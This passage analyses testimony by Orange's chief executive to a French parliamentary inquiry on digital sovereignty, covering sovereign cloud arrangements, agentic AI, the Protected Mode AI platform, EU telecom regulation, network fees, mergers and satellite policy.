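Witnesses disagreed about how gradual the decline would be. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the inquiry that the risks would take several half-years to become serious, because attackers need to get through several layers of defence. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, had been more pessimistic at an earlier hearing. He said that his firm makes 72 updates a day, many of them for security, and that he could not see how a cloud built on American technology would last a year without its partner's fixes. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Vincent Strubel,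 the director of ANSSI, has less of one, and his figures support Lucas's view. Researchers and companies disclose about 50,000 software vulnerabilities a year, and attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. Chatelain concluded that SecNumCloud does not protect a service against the loss of updates, and doubted that a cloud built on American technology could stay secure for even six months.

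Heydemann argued that a business that needs continuity is better off with Bleu than leaving Microsoft, because leaving would take too long in a geopolitical crisis and many companies could not afford it. She said that moving a company's entire environment off Microsoft takes several months. Moving every Orange workstation in every country to Live Collaboration, Orange's own package of open-source tools, would take three years.

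But three years is also a reason to start early. If Orange began migrating only after a cut-off, any workstations that relied on Bleu would need it to keep running for up to three years without any patches from Microsoft, which even Limantour did not promise. Bleu can cover a migration only if the migration is already well advanced when the updates stop.

### The rapporteur's case against Bleu

Latombe said Bleu was an intermediate solution that suited him, and Bothorel agreed. Chatelain disagreed, and in the report she regretted that Bleu would help Microsoft entrench its dominance, when SecNumCloud could have encouraged services built entirely on European technology.

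Heydemann and Chatelain agree on what Bleu is but differ on what its customers would do without it. Bleu gives legal protection, with little loss, to a company that would otherwise have stayed on ordinary Azure, but it leaves a company that would have moved to European software more dependent than it needed to be. Both kinds of customer probably exist. In 2025, for example, France's social affairs ministries studied Bleu and the state's own open-source suite as replacements for Microsoft's standard office package, so in their case Bleu was competing directly with a French alternative.

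Chatelain also rejected the wider idea that Europe has nothing comparable to offer. Heydemann had said that the hyperscalers were hard to give up more because of the tools around their storage, including those that apply AI to a company's data, than because of the storage itself. She had added that going without them raised problems of cost and speed. In response, the report cites estimates from Scaleway, itself a competitor, that it covers 90% of uses and costs almost 40% less on average. Better evidence is that the European Commission chose four European bids in April 2026 to supply EU institutions with cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years, although one of the winning groups included S3NS, which uses Google technology.

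They also disagreed on regulation. Heydemann had argued that European rules weaken the companies that pay for sovereign infrastructure. Chatelain wrote that no witness had given a concrete example of deregulation that would help the economy develop. But Heydemann had given one at the hearing, when she asked for an exemption for cable ships and explained which French businesses it would help. Chatelain may have found this example unconvincing or outside the inquiry's scope.

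### Agentic AI and Mythos

The one chance Heydemann saw to escape some of these dependencies was agentic AI. She called control of it "the battle of the future" and said it would decide whether Europe was digitally independent.

Heydemann's reasoning starts from the software Orange already rents. An AI agent that handles a customer's complaint has to read and change records in a program such as Salesforce, through a connector that the program's maker controls. If the maker allows only its own agents to connect, Orange depends on it for both the program and the agents. If the connectors are open, Orange can build its own agents and may later replace the program itself. Heydemann said that the software companies wanted to keep their systems closed, and that Orange had persuaded some American suppliers to change their terms and was still negotiating with others, but she named none of them. She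 also expected agentic AI to help Orange write some of the software it now buys.

This would loosen Orange's ties to software publishers, but an agent also needs a model, and the strongest models are mostly American. Heydemann hardly mentioned this at the hearing, though it was the main subject of her VivaTech keynote two months later. Chatelain cited the suspension of Anthropic's models, which had prompted that keynote, as proof that the threat of a cut-off had become real. Chatelain was also more wary of agents themselves than Heydemann was, warning that they considerably weaken human control.

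Latombe asked whether Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, had changed the situation. Heydemann called the threats from Mythos and from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, dizzying. She said attackers now exploited even minor known weaknesses immediately, while companies had to wait for their software suppliers to tell them about a flaw and then needed time to fix it. Companies also had to decide whether to use such models on their own systems, at the risk of finding more flaws than they could fix. France's largest groups had the skills to deal with this, she said, but their smaller suppliers often did not.

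Orange Cyberdefense sells automated protection to those smaller companies, and Heydemann called this one of its sources of growth, so she had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Her description still fits Strubel's figures, but it fits less well with her answer on Bleu, because if attackers exploit every known flaw at once, a cloud that stops receiving security updates is in danger long before it becomes obsolete.

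### Protected Mode

On 17 November 2026 Orange Business launched Protected Mode, a setting in Live Intelligence, its AI platform for companies. Constantin (2026), in *Orange’s Protected Mode runs OpenAI and Qwen models, not Anthropic’s*, reported that it offers models from the French companies Mistral and LightOn, from Google and OpenAI, and from China's Alibaba, which makes Qwen. The models, agents and documents stay in France, in Orange's data centres and on its Cloud Avenue platform. Live Intelligence has more than 150 customers, who can switch the mode on at no extra cost.

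Protected Mode reduces two kinds of dependence. No American cloud company holds the customer's documents, so OpenAI or Google should have nothing to hand over under a CLOUD Act order. A remote cut-off is also much harder if Orange runs its own copy of the model, as the arrangement suggests, because the developer cannot simply switch it off. Protected Mode is less vulnerable to a cut-off than Bleu because a model can keep working without updates from its developer, although the software around it still needs security fixes.

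An Orange Business spokesperson told Constantin that Protected Mode is not SecNumCloud-qualified at this stage, so its legal protection has not passed the test that Heydemann recommended to the deputies. At the hearing, Heydemann described Cloud Avenue as certified, but only the versions called Cloud Avenue SecNum and Cloud Avenue SecNum Dynamic are qualified. She also said that VMware's customers could move to Cloud Avenue without rewriting much, which suggests that it still uses VMware's technology.

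Orange also still depends on other companies for new models. OpenAI, Google or Alibaba could stop supplying new versions or change the licence, and without new versions the models Orange already has would soon fall behind. Offering both American and Chinese models spreads this risk, but both come from outside Europe. The only European models Orange offers are Mistral's and LightOn's, and customers don't have to use them.

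Orange Business' product chief, Anne-Marie Thiollet, said at the launch that businesses "no longer want to choose" between powerful AI and protecting their data. They still have to choose for some models, such as Anthropic's, which are available only in the platform's other setting, Open Mode. Open Mode runs on servers outside Orange, elsewhere in Europe or in Switzerland. An employee with access to both settings can switch between them with one click.

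## The campaign for different European telecom rules and larger operators

Keeping AI models and customers' documents in France, as Orange does with Protected Mode, requires investment in data centres and networks. In her opening statement in April 2026, Heydemann argued that EU rules leave operators too little money for that investment. In her view, Europe can't be sovereign without its own networks. She argues that operators will build them only if they earn enough from them and are large enough to spread the cost, and that EU rules limit both returns and size.

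Companies can spend higher returns on dividends or takeovers instead of investment. Latombe asked whether Orange could afford its investments while paying a relatively large dividend. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Heydemann answered that Orange had kept spending €600 million a year on research and still paid its shareholders. She added that its balance sheet could support the more than €4 billion needed to take control of MasOrange, its Spanish joint venture. Orange therefore has money to invest, and her complaint better fits other operators, many of which, she said, can no longer invest because of debts from building fibre and 5G.

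### The joint texts of 2025

In October 2025, Heydemann and 22 other executives signed an open letter to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, which the GSMA published as *A competitive Europe means a digital Europe*. They complained of "slow and timid actions" and asked for an overhaul of EU telecom law, the Digital Networks Act (DNA), that would simplify the rules and let operators grow. They wrote that only 2% of Europeans connect to standalone 5G, which doesn't rely on a 4G core network, compared with a quarter of Americans and more than 77% of people in China.

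Two of the signatories' other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. They put mobile operators' investment in rolling out 5G at more than €500 billion over a decade, but Europe's commercial 5G networks only opened around 2019, so the sum must include a good deal of spending on 4G. They also counted more than 100 mobile operators in 27 countries. That is about four per country, and households can't sign up with most of the operators in other countries. The count shows that few operators work on a European scale, but not that any national market has too many of them. The heads of the equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia, which gain when operators invest more, also signed.

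Heydemann and other chief executives made a more specific demand in a joint text from a Brussels industry event, reproduced in Advanced Television's *Europe’s telco leaders commit to tech leadership*. They wanted new EU merger guidelines that would let them reach European scale, "starting with in-market consolidation", meaning mergers between operators in the same country.

On 18 November 2025 she and Timotheus Höttges of Deutsche Telekom issued a joint statement, Orange and Deutsche Telekom's *Telecom Operators* (2025), at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. They named four elements of a sovereign digital Europe:

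- Control: resilient and secure digital infrastructure.
- Choice: European alternatives and interoperable systems where Europe has critical dependencies and the technology matters strategically.
- Competency: the skills and know-how to develop a European digital ecosystem.
- Critical size: scale, which they called a prerequisite for growth, competitiveness and investment.

Control here refers only to whether a network withstands faults and attacks. It does not cover who holds the rights to the AI models, a question Heydemann raised at VivaTech seven months later. Critical size, unlike the other elements, describes the companies that would provide sovereignty, two of which made the statement.

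For telecoms, they asked for a "fundamental overhaul" in line with Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. On AI, they wanted Europe to do more than consume foreign tools, and offered to give consumers access to AI tools and to supply specialised computing power to industry, universities and public bodies. On cloud services, they wanted the EU to define common sovereignty criteria in law and commit to promoting European services in public procurement. Orange and Deutsche Telekom had founded the European Sovereign Tech Industry Alliance (ESTIA) with ten other European companies to press for this, according to the text on Orange's site.

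The effect of the procurement request depends on what counts as European. A rule based on ownership and legal protection could admit Bleu, while one based on the origin of the software would exclude it. At the hearing, Heydemann said the planned EU cloud certificate was much less protective than SecNumCloud and that Orange was pushing in Brussels for a stricter version. She did not ask for European software to be a condition. The EU is now debating cloud policy in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. *Cloud- und KI-Gesetz* (heise online, 2026) reported that the Parliament's rapporteurs produced their draft position on the act in late November 2026.

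### Fair share

Before Heydemann ran Orange, operators were already asking large content platforms to contribute to the cost of the infrastructure that carries their services, a demand known as "fair share". Her predecessor, Stéphane Richard, was one of the four chief executives who made this demand in *United appeal of the four major European telecommunications companies*, by Álvarez-Pallete López, Höttges and colleagues.

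Heydemann said that large platforms account for 50% to 70% of the traffic on Orange's networks, and that its mobile traffic grows by 20% a year. At that rate, mobile traffic doubles in about four years, so Orange has to keep adding capacity. She said the platforms have no financial reason to send less data, because their business model depends on traffic growth. Orange is large enough to have persuaded some of them to adopt technology that reduces traffic. But it can't slow their data down, because net neutrality rules require operators to treat traffic equally, and it won't cut off services its customers want.

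At present, a platform pays for its own servers and for carrying its data to an operator's network. The operator's subscribers pay for delivery from there. Under fair share, the platform would also pay the operator for that delivery.

In her opening statement, Heydemann asked for a binding mechanism to make large platforms contribute. When Chatelain asked for details, she described something milder, "at least" a place of arbitration that would force platforms and operators to talk and reach agreements. She argued that five global platforms face at least four operators in every EU country, so an operator negotiating alone is at their mercy. (Some countries, such as Ireland, have only three mobile networks.) She did not say who would arbitrate or how they would set a price. An arbitrator would need a way to calculate how much of Orange's cost a given platform causes, which is largely what the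 dispute over fair share is about.

She also told the deputies that in the United States the platforms pay into a fund for rural networks. As of 2025, telecom companies financed the main American fund of this kind, and members of Congress had only proposed requiring platforms to contribute.

### What the traffic costs

Most of the cost of a fibre network comes from digging trenches and connecting homes, and it is much the same whether a household streams films every night or only reads email. A platform that produces half the traffic therefore doesn't necessarily cause half the cost. BEREC, the body of EU telecom regulators, made this point in a preliminary assessment in October 2022, which found that upgrades to handle more traffic cost very little compared with the network as a whole. Traffic affects the cost of mobile networks more, because a busy cell needs more equipment or spectrum.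 Heydemann's figure for mobile growth is therefore more relevant than her figure for the platforms' share.

Her evidence also weakens the claim that traffic keeps pushing investment up. She told Latombe that Orange had already made its big fibre investments, that the pressure had eased and that it was now investing less in France. Traffic growth has probably slowed too. Richard and his co-signatories wrote that data traffic was rising by up to 50% a year. Her figure was 20%, although the figures may not cover the same networks.

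Critics also dispute who causes the traffic. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, Stecher (2026) cites BEREC's view that consumers alone drive demand for online content. The article appeared on a site run by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. According to a commentary on Euronews (2026), fewer people would pay for fast connections without popular online services, and platforms typically pass extra costs on to consumers. In that case, Orange's subscribers would pay for their connection twice, once directly and again through more expensive film and music subscriptions.

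The platforms object to arbitration almost as strongly as to a direct charge. The lobby group CCIA Europe argued in *Why mandating IP dispute resolution inevitably leads to EU-wide network fees* (2025) that a large operator could use a mandatory procedure to demand payment for access to its subscribers. It also counted fewer than a dozen disputes in a decade among millions of interconnection agreements. That low count is consistent with a market that works well, but also with one in which operators don't start disputes they expect to lose, which is roughly how Heydemann describes Orange's position.

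Opposition extends beyond the companies that would pay. The non-profit Internet Society found no evidence of free riding or systemic market failure in *"Fair Share" and the Digital Networks Act (DNA)*. In *Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act (DNA)*, the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, unions and civil society, recommended ruling out mandatory payments based on traffic. Net-neutrality campaigners fear that operators could sell better treatment to some services, and epicenter.works' *Digital Networks Act* (2026) warned that one parliamentary draft contained loopholes for "paid fast lanes".

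The operators' association, Connect Europe (2026), replied that voluntary conciliation is not enough and that unresolved imbalances put Europe's connectivity goals at risk. This reply addresses the objection about bargaining power better than the one about cost. Orange could strengthen its case by publishing what an extra unit of mobile traffic costs it at busy hours and how much of that cost its subscribers already cover.

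### The Digital Networks Act in late 2026

The Commission adopted its proposal for the DNA on 21 January 2026. The proposal included a voluntary conciliation procedure, but no network fees and no binding way to settle disputes, according to Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026). Connect Europe was disappointed and saw a continuation of the status quo apart from the rules on spectrum, as Mann (2026) reported in *Europe’s telcos*. Heydemann took a similar view in April, when she welcomed long spectrum licences but said the Commission had missed the main problem, the economics of the sector.

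Members of the Parliament have since moved towards her position on platforms. *EU's proposed telecom rule revamp should include network fee debate, lawmaker says* (Newman, 2026) reports that Michał Kobosko, the liberal Polish member who leads the Parliament's work on the law, called network fees "the elephant in the room" in May. In June a draft opinion for the consumer-protection committee included mandatory conciliation. Kobosko's draft report, published in October, would make dispute resolution mandatory and create a category of "significant traffic providers", companies that originate or deliver at least 2% of peak downstream traffic in the EU. Stecher called the threshold arbitrary and asked how anyone would measure it across a decentralised internet. The threshold could also catch companies much smaller than Heydemann's five platforms, including networks that deliver video for European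 broadcasters.

Kobosko is less accommodating on other points. Krempl (2026) reported in *Streit über Glasfaser-Migration* that he accepts long or even unlimited spectrum licences, but only if operators use the frequencies and face regular competitive reviews. He would keep a simplified authorisation for companies active in several countries but leave supervision to each national regulator. An operator like Orange would have less paperwork but could still face different interpretations of the rules in each country.

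Heydemann also wants the EU to cut back the rules that make operators with market power open their networks to rivals. She said these rules were designed for monopolies and that regulators should now look at competition in each local market. Smaller operators have formed a lobby group to defend regulated access, according to Telecompaper's *Altnets form DNA Europe lobby group to preserve wholesale network access*. They have a good argument in France, because even a rival with its own fibre needs access to Orange's infrastructure. Heydemann told the deputies that Orange owns the underground ducts and the poles on which all operators' fibre depends.

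By late October the draft report was nearly at the stage where committee members propose amendments. The DNA is still a bill, and the Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it before any platform can face arbitration.

### Do fragmented rules favour American companies?

Heydemann said at the hearing that it is almost easier for a non-European company to reach critical size in Europe than for a European one. Orange operates in eight European countries, but when a service succeeds in one of them, the company can't immediately offer it across the EU because rules on data, consumer protection, security and payments differ. She said American web companies often set up in one member state and sell to the whole EU from there.

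Chatelain disagreed in the case of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. She had heard that disputes go to the country where a company is based, which in practice makes the Irish authority the European regulator, so fragmentation seemed fairly low to her. Heydemann accepted the point about Ireland but said that the French authority, the CNIL, reads the regulation much more strictly than others do, and offered to send examples.

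Their accounts are compatible. A company that serves all of Europe from Dublin deals mainly with one authority, while a company with shops, masts and subsidiaries in eight countries deals with several. The advantage depends on the type of business, not its nationality. A Swedish music service has it too, and an American company that bought eight national networks would lose it. Most of the largest web companies are American, so the rules may well favour American firms in practice, but that is a weaker claim than saying the EU treats European companies worse.

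Her example of text messages and WhatsApp is less convincing. She said the ePrivacy directive, an older law on confidential communications, binds telecom operators but does not apply to web companies at all. However, the directive's confidentiality rules have also covered services such as WhatsApp since December 2020, because the EU widened its legal definition of a communications service. Operators still have some duties that messaging apps do not, and she cited helping with judicial investigations. Chatelain thought lawmakers had failed to foresee how important messaging apps would become, and the later change in the definition supports that explanation.

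The general complaint about cost has better support. *Delivering EU scale in connectivity* (2026), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, says that providers active in several countries face separate national procedures and inconsistent supervision. The DNA's "single passport" would let them notify one regulator and operate in the other countries they list. Simpler data rules are also under discussion, and the member states agreed their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Both reforms would help American companies as well as European ones.

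### Mergers and investment

Heydemann told the deputies that consolidation in telecoms was "essential". She said a country's market leader can invest much more than the third or fourth operator, so the smaller ones must merge or sell their infrastructure to reduce their debts. Orange merged its Spanish business with MásMóvil, while Telecom Italia sold its fixed network to the American investment firm KKR. Mergers bear on sovereignty because a weak operator may sell a national network to a foreign owner, as in the Italian case.

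The national competition authorities of Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal disagree. In BWB's *Statement by six National Competition Authorities on the telecommunications market*, they argued that lenient merger control can harm consumers and weaken investment and innovation. In their view, size alone doesn't create efficient infrastructure, and competition pushes companies to invest.

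The best-known economic study of the question partly supports each side. In *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (2018), Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared prices and investment in 33 countries between 2002 and 2014. They estimated that, compared with no merger, an average merger from four operators to three raised customers' bills by about 16% and investment per operator by about 19%. They found no significant change in the industry's total investment. Investment per operator can rise without increasing the total because fewer operators are investing. For example, four operators that invest 100 each spend 400 in total, while three that invest 119 each spend 357.

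Heydemann is therefore probably right that a merged operator invests more than each predecessor did, but total investment in the country may not rise. A merger can still improve networks if the companies stop duplicating masts and spend the savings on coverage or resilience. Whether they do depends on the terms authorities set and how much competition remains.

Her comparison with the United States also weakens her argument. She said that American telecom prices are much higher than European ones and that network coverage there is much worse. Distance explains part of the coverage gap, but the example hardly suggests that larger operators and higher prices are enough to produce better networks.

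Heydemann defends competition more readily when Orange is the buyer. Chatelain asked whether Orange was considering combining Orange Marine, its cable-ship subsidiary, with Alcatel Submarine Networks, a state-owned company that sells Orange undersea equipment. Heydemann answered that no such project existed and that France should avoid creating a monopoly. Orange's subscribers could make the same argument about mobile operators. They may have reason to, because Heydemann said Orange had the means to take part in consolidation in France, where the future of its rival SFR was under discussion.

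### Equipment, cable ships and satellites

Her objection to the revised Cybersecurity Act is also about having too few suppliers. She said the draft would drastically cut the number of equipment makers that operators may use in critical parts of their networks. Operators would have to replace working equipment at their own expense, then buy from the one or two remaining suppliers. She asked for proportionate duties and for compensation, arguing that a political decision, not a commercial failure, would force the replacement. The request is reasonable, but compensation would move the cost from Orange's shareholders to taxpayers. The Parliament was assigning the lead roles on the law in February 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU Parliament roles assigned for Digital Networks Act, Cybersecurity Act*).

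Heydemann objected to the planned extension of the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies pay for the carbon they emit, to cable ships. Orange Marine has six ships that lay and repair undersea cables. She said ships based in a European port would need allowances even for work outside Europe, while rivals based elsewhere would not. Owners could avoid the charge by moving their ships, so Europe would lose the ships without any fall in emissions. She wanted the EU to exempt cable ships, or at least adapt the system before it applied to them. Bothorel agreed that the charge threatened a strategic fleet, and Chatelain declined to open the debate. Another remedy would be to charge ships according to where they work instead of where they are based.

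Heydemann expected satellites to be the most serious test of European strategy over the following eighteen months. Satellites can now connect directly to ordinary phones in places without a mast, and the EU is due to allocate frequencies in the 2 GHz band for such services in 2027. The Commission was treating sovereignty as a point in a bidder's favour, but she wanted it to be a condition of eligibility, along with a duty to sell wholesale access to mobile operators. Otherwise, she argued, an American company could recover its costs at home, serve Europe cheaply and reach customers without going through European networks.

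Europe has few alternatives to American satellites. Heydemann said that Iris², the EU's planned satellite constellation, would not be running before 2029 or 2030 and could not serve phones before 2031 or 2032, if it ever did. A strict condition in 2027 might therefore leave frequencies unused for years, or favour European companies that rely on American satellites. Orange's partnership with the American company AST SpaceMobile and its European joint venture, SatCo, is an example of the latter. Like Bleu, it combines a European company with American technology.

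She called Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's SpaceX, "a competitor". Orange distributes Eutelsat and OneWeb instead, but occasionally includes Starlink when a business customer asks for a satellite back-up. Orange was also testing Starlink's phone service in rural Spain, but she said it did not intend to roll the service out. The test used Orange's own mobile frequencies, so Orange kept control of the spectrum. She said this would not work permanently, because Orange needs those frequencies for ordinary traffic and uses different ones in France and Spain, which would cause interference in the Pyrenees. Höttges, who signed the sovereignty statement with her, has instead partnered Deutsche Telekom with Starlink on a plan that, by Heydemann's account, would cover 140 million European subscribers by 2028.
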